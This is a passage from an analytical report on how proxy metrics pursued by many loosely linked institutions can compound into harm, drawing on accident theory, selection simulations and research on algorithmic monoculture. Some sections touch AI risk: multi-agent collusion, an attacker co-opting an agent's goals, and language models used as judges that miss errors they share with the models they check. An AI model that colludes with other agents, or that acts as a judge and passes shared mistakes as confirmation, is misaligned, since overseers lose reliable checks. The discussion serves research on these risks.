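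That possibility is hard to weigh because Jedlička gives no way to predict when such a reaction will come or which side will win. He acknowledges that a defeated uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that past escapes may reflect survivorship bias, since only societies that survived can look back on them. His historical cases also count partly against him, because the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

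Resistance also works better against some harms than others. Weavers could see the looms that threatened their work, and a screenwriter knows who wants to replace her. Many mild optimizations spread small losses over people who may never connect them with a metric. An applicant who loses a university place to someone with an inflated grade may not find out that it happened, and has no obvious target to resist.

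## The case that the links between institutions decide the matter

A teacher who rounds up a grade does more damage if the university admits students on grades alone than if it also tests them. Some researchers think that, in general, the number of institutions pursuing proxies matters less than how one institution's decisions feed into another's. The best-developed version of the idea comes from the study of industrial accidents.

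### Complexity and coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that adding warnings and safeguards cannot make some technologies safe, because every safeguard adds complexity and may create new kinds of accident. He identified two features that make a system dangerous.

Interactive complexity means parts of a system affect one another in ways its operators did not plan and cannot readily see. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm an earlier one, so a fault can spread in directions that are harder to follow. Tight coupling means one step triggers the next quickly and automatically, with little slack to stop or repair the process. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article, Perrow lists the signs of tight coupling: the process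 can't be delayed, the steps have a fixed order, and substitutes exist only where a designer provided them.

A system can be complex, tightly coupled, or both. A dam is easy to understand but tightly coupled, so if one part gives way the others soon follow. A university is complex because it is full of unplanned interactions, but it is loosely coupled, since another teacher can cover for an absent one and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

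Perrow developed the theory from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things went wrong. Three had happened before, the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device, and the staff could easily have handled any one alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. Following their training, the operators cut back the high-pressure flow of cooling water, which made matters worse. More than half the core melted, and Perrow thinks all of it could have melted if someone who arrived two hours later had not seen what was wrong.

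Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it results from how the system is built, even if it is very rare. Most accidents are not of this kind. He attributes the Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger disasters to large, avoidable mistakes.

The links between institutions can matter more than the number of institutions. Suppose a thousand institutions each make a small error on 1 percent of days, independently of one another, and harm follows only when two linked institutions err on the same day. If they form a ring, with each linked to its two neighbors, there are 1,000 links and harm occurs about once every ten days. If every institution is linked to every other, there are 499,500 links and harm occurs about fifty times a day, even though the number of institutions and their error rate are the same.

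### From power plants to metrics

In Perrow's terms, a score is tightly coupled when it triggers action by rule, immediately and without appeal. It is interactively complex when the people who use it do not know what else depends on it.

| Interactions | Coupling | One of Perrow's examples | An ordinary metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Loose | Post office | A library's visitor count, which its managers discuss once a year |
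| Simple | Tight | Dam | A courier's rating on an app that instantly suspends anyone below 4.6 stars, if nobody else uses the rating |
| Complex | Loose | University | A university ranking, which students, donors and employers weigh against other information |
| Complex | Tight | Nuclear plant | A bond's credit rating, when clauses in many separate contracts force investors to sell after a downgrade |

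The same metric can move from one row to another. An investor who can decide how to respond to a credit rating has some slack, but a clause that forces a sale removes it. The high-school grade in the San Diego case is complex but fairly loose, because the university's placement exam catches many unprepared students before they start calculus.

The Mars Polar Lander is a clear example of a proxy that was too tightly coupled. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) recounts how the lander's software took signals from the landing legs to mean that the craft had touched down. The legs also produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, so the software shut down the engines and the craft crashed. The legs, engines and software all worked as specified, but the designers had not considered how they would interact.

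Decisions made in separate organizations can together cause an accident. Leveson and colleagues cite an analysis of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision may have been sensible given what the person making it knew, but nobody knew how the decisions would combine.

Perrow describes a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers) that found it could make more money by moving premiums between currencies. It hired more traders, cut the number of property inspectors, and encouraged the rest to accept overly risky properties, since more premiums meant more money to trade. Losses on those properties increased, but the trading profits more than covered them, and the public suffered the additional fires and explosions. The currency traders had no reason to think about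 fire safety, and competition would not have corrected the company, because it was making money. Perrow doesn't name the company or give figures, so the story is better evidence that such links exist than that they are common.

Slack is also expensive. Perrow notes that Canada's nuclear reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient. Likewise, approving loans automatically by credit score is cheaper than paying someone to read each application. Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are also hard to manage. Tight coupling requires quick decisions from the top, where people can see the whole system, but complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the trouble, who are more likely to understand it. Perrow found no clear way to meet both requirements.

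Perrow thinks a group of organizations can also have a system accident. In his example, dioxins contaminated a government office building in Binghamton, New York, after a simple equipment failure. The organizations involved fought over the cause, the risk, the responsibility and the cleanup, and their disputes set off a cascade of further failures.

Perrow also reports evidence that most links are looser than he had feared. In 2000, many computers could not handle the date, and cash machines, card systems and power plants had problems, but these failures stayed isolated. Although extensive repairs beforehand had prevented many others, he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. A plant or an airplane may be tightly coupled internally while its connections to other systems leave plenty of ways around a failure. If institutions are usually like this, the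 worst damage from proxies should be concentrated in a few tightly coupled places.

### When the parts have goals of their own

Unlike a pump in a power plant, institutions try to look good on indicators, and they adapt to one another. In *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, David Manheim, who helped draw up the four mechanisms of Goodhart's law, lists five ways interacting optimizers can fail. The hospital and charity examples below are this report's own, and the others are his.

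- Accidental steering: one agent changes the situation in a way another did not expect, so that the other's proxy stops working. Suppose every hospital in a region cuts its spare beds to raise its occupancy score and counts on its neighbors to take any overflow. In a bad flu season, none of them has room.
- Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. Two charities that house homeless families might bid against each other for the same apartments and end up housing fewer people.
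- Adversarial misalignment: an opponent exploits what the victim fails to understand about the situation. A chess engine can choose the openings its opponent plays worst.
- Input spoofing and filtering: someone supplies false evidence or hides true evidence. A seller can post fake reviews or discourage unhappy customers from writing any.
- Goal co-option: someone changes what the victim is trying to achieve, for example by attacking the computer system it runs on and altering its goals.

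Accidental steering and coordination failure can happen without ill intent, so they matter most if the harm comes from ordinary managers making small improvements. In the hospital example, the first few hospitals to cut their spare beds may do no harm, because the others still have room. The other three failures, as Manheim describes them, involve someone taking advantage of a victim, although that person may only want to win. Filtering can also happen by accident, as when a hospital surveys its patients by email and misses those who don't use it.

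Manheim was unsure whether his list of failures was complete or whether its categories overlapped. Most of his examples involve two parties, and he could not find any failures that required three or more. This is a significant gap for a question about long chains of institutions. Four failures together caused the accident at Three Mile Island, so a search limited to pairs would have missed it.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, cover similar ground for AI agents. They distinguish miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion, in which agents cooperate when they should compete. They name seven factors that can lead to these outcomes. Agents may have private information or be unable to make promises that others trust. Competition and training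 may select for bad behavior. Agents that adapt to one another can create feedback loops, and a group may develop goals or abilities that no member has alone. Interactions between agents also give attackers new opportunities. Finally, through what the paper calls network effects, a small change in the agents or their connections can greatly change the whole group's behavior.

Network effects are the closest to Perrow's theory. Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to make networks faster and denser. Faster interactions leave people less time to step in, as in the 2010 flash crash, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Denser connections give operators more possible interactions to understand. Many agents may also run on the same few underlying models, and would then tend to make the same mistakes.

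Hammond and colleagues tested in a small experiment what happens when each agent works from the previous one's output. They had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, rewrite 100 news articles several times in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, the model tried to answer ten factual questions about the original article. Its accuracy fell from about 96 percent initially to below 60 percent by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of about 6 percent of the remaining correct answers at each step.

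Critch's argument about small shortfalls requires this kind of sequence, in which each rewrite starts from whatever the last one left. Newer models would probably lose less at each step. A more basic limitation is that nobody compared the rewrites with the original or rejected a bad one. The experiment shows how quickly errors can build up without checks, but an editor who had the original could have corrected them at any point.

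### Organizations that rarely fail

Perrow's critics point to organizations that perform such checks every day. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Almost the whole crew changes about every forty months. Perrow's theory implies that such an operation will eventually have a serious accident, even if rarely, but the crews performed very well day after day.

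Rochlin and colleagues credit constant training and an unusual rule about authority. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck must stop flight operations if he sees a danger, without asking a superior, and nobody will punish him if he is wrong. The university equivalent would be a clerk who could hold up any offer of admission because a transcript looked odd, and would face no penalty if the transcript turned out to be genuine. Such habits take continual effort to maintain. When one carrier lost just two weeks of preparation to budget cuts, the risks to its crew and equipment were visibly higher.

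Leveson and colleagues doubt that most organizations could copy the carriers. In peacetime, a carrier can delay its flights without serious consequences, so safety rarely conflicts with its other goals. The sailor's authority also works because he can only stop a landing, and stopping is almost always safe when there is little other traffic. At busy airports, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to planes taking off from another runway. Stopping is also safer in some institutions than in others. Holding back a doubtful transcript delays one student, but a bank that holds back a doubtful payment may cause the person waiting for it to default on a debt.

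The researchers also chose organizations for their good safety records, so it is hard to know whether the practices they describe caused those records. Leveson and colleagues think loose coupling explains the safety of air traffic control, one of the main cases in the studies. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep planes far enough apart that they have time to correct a mistake. This counts against Perrow's pessimism about particular industries, but it supports the view that links matter, since loosening them seems to have made flying safer.

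The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified records of close calls with US nuclear weapons. According to Perrow, Sagan found the high-reliability school inadequate. *Limits of safety*, a conference paper by Sagan, gives three reasons why safety is limited: backup devices often share a hidden weakness, tight coupling spreads failures quickly, and people protect their own group's interests instead of learning from accidents. The point about backups also applies to metrics. A lender that checks one credit score against another gains little if both scores come from the same faulty records.

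But the close calls do not settle the dispute. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and Leveson and colleagues observe that we can read Sagan's cases as proof of either extraordinary luck or effective defenses.

### Can anyone measure the links in advance?

Leveson and colleagues also argue that Perrow defined complexity and coupling too vaguely to predict much. He rated aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, and mining as much less so, yet commercial flying has a very low accident rate and mining has always been dangerous. Perrow could answer that mining accidents are mostly simple equipment failures, which his theory does not cover. But if investigators decide only after an accident whether it counts, the theory becomes harder to test. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he may have judged some systems partly by how often they failed.

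Better measurement is possible, at least within an industry. Perrow cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that found ways to measure both features in the petroleum industry, and whose findings supported his theory. Leveson and colleagues recommend judging each system by its actual design instead of assigning a whole industry to one category.

With metrics, coupling should be easier to measure than complexity. Anyone with access to a contract or an admissions rule can check whether a score triggers action automatically, how soon, and whether there is an appeal. Complexity is harder because the dangerous connections are the ones people don't know about. A fair test would rate a set of metrics on both features in advance, then compare the losses that followed. Otherwise, it is too easy to look at a disaster and conclude that the links must have been tight.

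### Five points in dispute

The three positions disagree on five questions.

| Question | The damage adds up | The damage stays small | The links decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do mild steps sum to strong optimization? | Yes, because competition keeps pushing everyone a little further | No, because losses grow only in proportion to the work | Only if the steps use up the same resource or cross the same threshold |
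| Do institutions share errors? | Yes, because they face the same incentives | Often not, so their errors partly cancel out | It depends on how many rely on the same source, such as one rating or AI model |
| What does competition reward? | Better scores, even if the goal suffers | Serving customers well, because firms that steer badly lose money | Often speed and low cost, which reduce slack |
| Does judgment survive handoffs, where one organization accepts another's output? | Less and less, because those who insist on it fall behind | Usually, because owners and customers can refuse bad work | Only if someone has the time and authority to reject what arrives |
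| Can people see the drift? | Often not, because the indicators keep improving | Yes, soon enough to resist | Each institution sees its own part, but few people see how the parts interact |

The answers to these questions also affect one another. An error that every institution shares may do little harm if people can catch it when work passes between institutions, but they will miss it if they check the work against the same faulty score. Noticing the drift may also do little good if the first institution to act on it loses business to those that do not.

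## Can many mild optimizers do the work of one strong one?

Mild steps could add up to strong optimization in at least three ways. Institutions can choose one after another from the same pool of candidates, they can draw on the same limited resource, or the best scorers can outlast the rest and pass on their habits.

### Choosing among the winners

Suppose 1,000 students compete for one scholarship, ten from each of 100 schools. Every school nominates the student with its highest exam mark. Each of ten districts then forwards the student with the highest mark among its ten nominees, and the state gives the scholarship to the district winner with the highest mark. Nobody compares more than ten students, yet the winner always has the highest mark of all 1,000, because the student with that mark comes top in every group she enters. These 111 mild choices give the same result as one official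 who reads every mark and picks the highest.

In general, k stages that each keep the best of n candidates are equivalent to a single stage that keeps the best of nᵏ. Six stages that each keep the best of ten would be equivalent to one search through a million candidates.

Mild selection adds up to strong selection only if each stage chooses among the previous stage's winners. A thousand offices that each pick from their own list of ten make many more choices than the schools, districts and state do, but their selection is never stricter than the best of ten, because no office chooses among another's winners.

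Every stage also has to use the same mark. Suppose a mark is ability plus an error that varies as much as ability does, as in the earlier example of the office choosing a project. If the districts and the state set their own exams, a student who passed the school exam by luck will need to be lucky again. The table compares one exam with three separate ones. In the middle row, half of the variance in each exam's error is common to all three, perhaps because they all reward the same expensive coaching. The figures for separate exams are approximate.

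| Exams | Winner's last mark | Winner's true ability | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark used at all three stages | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Three exams that share half their error | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Three exams with unrelated errors | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The top scorer across three exams with unrelated errors is slightly better than the top scorer on a single exam, and her score exaggerates her ability much less. If the exams share half their error, the top scorer is no better than with a single exam, so a chain of institutions gains little from using three measures with the same errors.

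All three methods still pick a student far above the average of zero. Stacking does harm only where strong selection would. Suppose one candidate in a thousand has stolen the answers, gets a perfect mark and knows none of the material. A school choosing among ten candidates has about a 1 percent chance of nominating a cheat. If all three stages use that same mark, a cheat wins the scholarship about 63 percent of the time, although no stage is less careful than a single school would be. A new exam at the district stage would probably stop the cheat.

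### Drawing on one budget

Institutions that never choose from the same pool can still compete for the same time, money or land. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents the model behind Neth's example of happiness and beauty. In the model, a designer gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some attributes of the world, and the machine changes the world step by step to raise the proxy's value. Each attribute has a minimum value.

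If the process settles down, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could reduce one of them slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and get a higher score. In the paper's example, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four attributes can sum to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, and the other two attributes fall to zero, the total can't exceed about 14.

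Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify when this is sure to do harm, using a condition called compactness. Roughly, it means that for any level of value you choose, changing the world far enough in any direction, ignoring the floors, leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If the condition holds, maximizing an incomplete proxy can push true value below any level, provided the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough.

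Neth objects that compactness is too weak, because the floor may not be low enough for harm to follow. Neth also objects that it is too strong, because it rules out any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, and such a limit doesn't make proxies safe. If we rescale the values of the states in an example to lie between zero and one without changing their order, maximizing the proxy leads to the same state as before, but compactness no longer holds.

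Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which compares the end of the process with the present. It holds if a feature the proxy omits is above its floor today, and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. In his example, true value is happiness x plus beauty y, the proxy is x alone, and true value can't exceed about 4.25 without beauty. Actual Balance therefore holds if both features start at 3, but fails if both start at 2.

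The example has a single optimizer, but we can divide its work among 1,000 institutions. x and y both start at 3. Each institution in turn raises x by the same amount, about 0.00125, and lowers y only when the resource limit requires it.

| Institutions that have acted | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 469 | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 801 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 900 | 4.12 | 1.36 | 5.49 |
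| 1,000 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The first 470 or so institutions use up spare resources and only raise true value. The next 330 cancel that gain, and the last 200 take true value well below where it started. All the steps in x are the same size, but each reduces beauty by more than the one before. Just after the spare resources run out, one institution's step lowers true value by about 0.0006. The last institution's step lowers it by about 0.022, about 36 times as much.

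Small increases in homework could add up to harm. If each of a pupil's ten teachers sets another ten minutes a night, the first few additions may replace television and the last few may replace sleep. A teacher who tried the extra ten minutes while the others changed nothing would find that it helped.

The harm compounds, since any one of the institutions acting alone would have improved matters. Reform can therefore do more than a simple sum would suggest. Halving the number of institutions, or the size of their steps, would leave true value at about 6.56, removing all of the harm instead of half. The final state is exactly the one that a single relentless optimizer of x would have reached.

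That match depends on every institution pushing x. If half of them pushed y instead, the two groups would reach the limit with about 3.32 of each feature and stay there because their pushes would balance. True value would be about 6.64, the highest possible. A mix of proxies can therefore protect the public, as long as each important feature is used as a proxy by some institution.

The starting point matters too. If both features start at 2 and the institutions' steps are large enough to take x to its maximum, true value climbs from 4 to 6 as the first 890 or so institutions act. The rest bring it down to 4.25, undoing most of the gain.

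Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The machine could leave unmentioned attributes alone, which in the table would stop x at 3.58. Or the designer could keep replacing the proxy with one that favors whatever currently adds the most value for the resources it uses. The second remedy requires the machine to change the world slowly enough for people to react, which mild optimization makes easier. But Neth points out that choosing the right replacement requires measuring the things that were too hard to measure in the first place. He prefers the looser rule of stopping when things start getting worse. With a thousand institutions, even this rule requires someone to watch the total, because no institution could detect a loss of 0.0006 from its own step.

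### Selecting again and again

Small differences can also build up over time if institutions that score badly close and those that score well train their successors. The average institution can then become more focused on the proxy even if no institution changes its behavior.

Braganza simulates this in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*. His model usually has 100 agents, which could be people or organizations. Each agent has a level of effort, e, and a practice, which he represents as a direction. An agent's practice can point straight at the proxy, straight at the goal, or somewhere in between. The goal angle, γ, is the angle between proxy and goal, and θ is the angle between the proxy and the agent's practice. An agent then produces

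proxy score = e cos θ

contribution to the goal = e cos(γ − θ)

A goal angle of zero means the proxy is perfect. At 45 degrees, an agent with effort 10 who aims only at the proxy scores 10 and contributes about 7.1 to the goal, while one who aims only at the goal contributes 10 and scores about 7.1. At 90 degrees, aiming only at the proxy contributes nothing to the goal, and at 120 degrees it does 5 units of harm.

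In each round, agents first adjust their effort by weighing its burden against the reward for outscoring rivals and, in some versions, the personal satisfaction of serving the goal. Then a fixed share of agents, those with the lowest proxy scores, count as losers, and each has a 10 percent chance of being removed. A successor replaces each removed agent and inherits the practice of a randomly chosen winner, with a random change of typically about two degrees.

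When agents get no personal satisfaction from the goal, selection pushes practices all the way to the proxy. Braganza found that with moderate satisfaction and a goal angle of 45 degrees, the drift stopped short of the proxy over 10,000 rounds. This is because agents who care about the goal work harder when their work serves it. An agent whose practice drifts very close to the proxy scores better per hour of work, but no longer finds the work worth much effort, and so tends to lose.

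Braganza calls this resting point the equilibrium level of corruption. It depends mainly on the quality of the proxy and on how much agents care about the goal. Stronger competition makes agents reach it sooner but hardly changes where they stop. Agents who could also choose their own practices, instead of only inheriting them, stopped about twice as far from the proxy.

In this model, repeated mild selection therefore matches a strong optimizer only if agents care about nothing but the proxy. At equilibrium, agents value the goal and know they contribute little to it, but competition keeps them where they are, a condition Braganza calls lock-in. He also assumes that every agent has the same permanent concern for the goal. If the people who cared most quit first, or if newcomers learned to care less, this concern would limit the drift less.

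Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, had earlier simulated a competition without that brake. Their 100 laboratories never cheat and never deliberately respond to incentives. Each has a level of effort between 1 and 100, which represents how rigorous its methods are, and all of them start at 75. Rigor takes time, so at each step a laboratory with effort e begins a new study with probability

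h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

One new hypothesis in ten is true. A laboratory detects a true one with probability W, which starts at 0.8, and wrongly confirms a false one with probability

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. These formulas give the following output for a laboratory that tests only new hypotheses.

| Effort | Chance of confirming a false hypothesis | Papers per 100 steps | True findings | False findings |
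|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 | 60.0 |

At the end of each step, the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closes. The most successful of another random ten then founds a new laboratory, which inherits its parent's methods. One time in a hundred, the new laboratory's effort differs from its parent's, typically by about one point. Both the selection and the changes are mild. A laboratory that cuts its effort from 75 to 74 publishes only about 0.6 percent more papers.

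Over a million steps, averaged across 50 runs, that small advantage drove effort down and false findings up. Someone who wanted only publications would choose the lowest possible effort right away, and selection moves the whole population toward that same level without anyone choosing it. When Smaldino and McElreath instead held effort fixed and let W change, laboratories evolved until they confirmed every hypothesis they tested.

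Laboratories with the lowest effort in the model also make more true discoveries, so by that measure science improves. But readers can't tell which findings are true, and the share of papers that are right falls from nearly two in three at an effort of 75 to about one in eight at an effort of 1. This decline is a proxy failure only if the false findings do more harm than the extra true ones do good, which seems likely when doctors or other researchers act on the false ones.

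Replication slowed the decline in effort but didn't stop it. Smaldino and McElreath made half of all studies repeat earlier ones, and penalized a laboratory by 100 times the value of a new paper whenever one of its findings failed to replicate. Effort still fell, because some careless laboratories escaped being caught and outproduced everyone else. In a 2023 correction, they reported that a coding error had made laboratories use their initial replication rate in runs where the rate was supposed to evolve, and said that their conclusions still held. The error should not have affected runs with a fixed rate. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* reproduced the original decline in separate code before testing audits as a remedy.

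The simulation tells us little about how fast this would happen. One laboratory in a hundred closes at each step, so the whole population is replaced about 10,000 times in a million steps. Real laboratories have existed for far fewer generations than that. They can also change their methods deliberately, which could speed up a decline or reverse it.

### What would tell them apart

Only the scholarship example feeds one institution's output into the next, and even there the schools never adapt to what the state wants. Neth acknowledges that the model he examines leaves out strategic interaction, and the thousand institutions in the extended version affect one another only by using up the same resources. Braganza's agents all pursue one proxy and interact only through the ranking. The laboratories copy methods and sometimes retest one another's findings, but none of them bases a decision on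 another's publication count. The damage from mild choices can therefore add up without linked proxies, but these models don't show how much worse links would make it.

Different evidence would support each explanation.

| How mild choices add up | When the damage should appear | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among earlier winners | With the first group of candidates | Scores at every stage, later performance, and whether the stages make the same errors |
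| Drawing on one budget | Suddenly, once spare resources run out | Total use of the resource, and the condition of whatever the proxies omit |
| Selecting again and again | Gradually, over generations of institutions | Which institutions open, close or change their methods |

If stacked selection causes the overestimate, replacing one stage's test with an unrelated one should reduce it for the very next group of candidates. If the harm comes from a shared budget, two regions with identical metrics should fare differently when one has more slack, and the harm should shrink quickly when some institutions stop optimizing. Harm from repeated selection would take longer to reverse, because the poor methods would already have spread.

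Selection can also look like a deliberate response to incentives. Incentives are the better explanation if surviving institutions changed their methods, and selection is the better one if newcomers had worse methods than the institutions they replaced. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of published research in the social and behavioral sciences and found that the average chance of detecting a small effect was 24 percent, with no trend between 1960 and 2011. The lack of a trend fits a field at equilibrium better than one still in decline, but determining how the field got there would require a history of which laboratories used which methods.

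## When do errors pass along, pile up or cancel?

Suppose a teacher's grades have a correlation of 0.9 with what students actually know, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A university turns the grades into an admissions score, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the grades, and an employer builds its own score from the university's. If each score depends on the one before it and on nothing earlier, the correlation between students' knowledge and the score after k links is

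rᵏ

where r is the correlation at each link. With r at 0.9, this comes to 0.59 after five links and 0.35 after ten, even though every institution read the score it received fairly accurately.

If the scores follow bell curves, an employer who could see the true values of ten applicants would, on average, hire someone 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing by the first score in the chain gives 1.39, the fifth gives 0.91 and the tenth gives 0.54. Most of the benefit of choosing is gone by the tenth score, but the employer still does better than by picking at random. A long chain of this kind therefore causes waste but no net harm.

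Measuring the goal afresh restores correlation lost along the chain. If the sixth institution tests the students itself, and its test is as good as the teacher's grades, the correlation returns to 0.9, and the tenth score ends up at 0.59 instead of 0.35. Even the best combination of the new test and the inherited score raises the correlation only from 0.90 to 0.91. Critch's million steps, each 0.9999 aligned, follow the same formula, and a perfect fresh measurement every thousand steps would keep the result above 0.9.

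The direction of the errors matters too. If each of ten institutions moves a mark up or down by one point at random, the total error is typically about three points, because some of the moves cancel. If all ten raise it by one point, the total error is ten points. If everyone gets the same ten points, the ranking doesn't change, but a fixed pass mark becomes easier to reach.

### A thousand institutions with the same blind spot

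Now let institutions work side by side. If n institutions each make an error with a variance of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of c, the variance of their average error is

c + (1 − c)/n

Adding institutions shrinks only the second part. When c is 0.1, the average of 1,000 institutions is only about as reliable as the average of ten independent ones.

| Correlation between errors (c) | Ten institutions are worth | A thousand institutions are worth |
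|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A correlation of 0.1 doesn't require much sharing. Suppose 1,000 lenders each buy a credit model from one of five equally popular vendors, and the vendor's mistakes account for half the variance of each lender's errors. Two lenders with the same vendor have a correlation of 0.5, and two with different vendors have none. About one pair in five shares a vendor, so the average correlation is 0.1. If all the lenders then adopted the same AI model, the average would rise to 0.5. A common reporting standard has a similar effect, because a cost that the standard omits is missing from every firm's accounts. The safety of a bundle of mortgages also depends on how correlated the defaults are.

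Sharing an error raises the average harm only when harm rises faster than the number of failures. Suppose each of 1,000 lenders misjudges the market one year in twenty and then needs rescuing, and an insurance fund can rescue 100 lenders a year. If the lenders err independently, about 50 need rescuing each year and the fund almost never runs out. If they all err together, none need rescuing in nineteen years out of twenty, and all 1,000 do in the other year. The average is 50 a year in both cases, but the shared error does more damage because the fund cannot rescue 900 of the lenders that fail together.

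Sharing can lower average quality even in ordinary times. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Chance decides which firm goes first, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, or it can buy a more accurate ranking produced by an algorithm. The two staffs make separate mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

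Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. Each firm's staff put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. The figures below are the average value of a firm's hire under the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
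|---|---|---|
| Its staff | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with 1.236 instead of 1.241. When both use it, the firm that hires second has to take the second name on the list. With its own ranking, it could often hire its own first choice, who is better on average than the second name on an equally accurate list. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions on the rankings, for any level of staff accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect.

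In this example the loss is less than half a percent. Two recent papers suggest that *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, also causes limited loss in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss is modest if firms are free to refuse the shared algorithm. It also compares ordinary monoculture, firms that each use a different algorithm, and a shared ranking that pools several algorithms. The pooled ranking did best, slightly ahead of the firms using different algorithms, so sharing is harmless if what everyone shares contains enough independent information.

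### How independent are AI models?

Pooling several AI models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while random choices would have matched 33 percent of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99.8 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

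Models from the same company tended to agree more, as did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more with one another, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. Some of the agreement may arise because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, an effect the study's measure does not separate out.

More recent papers estimate c directly. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model, which makes ten of them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. In a simulated prediction market, ten such agents together got 67.6 percent of questions right, while a single agent got 70.2 percent. Using different models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.77 between three forecasting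 models, which by the formula above makes them worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, though the paper gives 1.3. A community of human forecasters was much more accurate than the best of the three models.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows that averaging the estimates of different models leaves the errors they share. Fifteen small models made rough numerical estimates. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers scattered almost independently around their own average, so averaging removes that scatter. But the average errors of different models on the same question had a correlation of about 0.65, even after adjustments for extreme cases. At that correlation, averaging any number of models reduces error no more than averaging about one and a half independent ones would.

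These estimates depend on which models researchers compare. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that when all the models in a comparison are alike, a statistical analysis tends to attribute their shared mistakes to hard questions. Researchers can detect the shared error only when they include models that behave differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers can overstate how diverse a group of models is.

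Correlated models can still be useful. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that ranked real resumes with language models. Firms made the worst hires when they all used one randomly chosen model and the best when they used the latest models, whose accuracy outweighed their similarity. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models and each interviewed its top quarter, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had instead picked applicants independently at random, only 0.3 percent would have got none, although some of the 20 percent may have suited none of the jobs. But in a version where each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

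The risk is greatest where one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct when it would have made the same mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that people overseeing such a system may take a shared failure for confirmation.

### When fixing one error makes things worse

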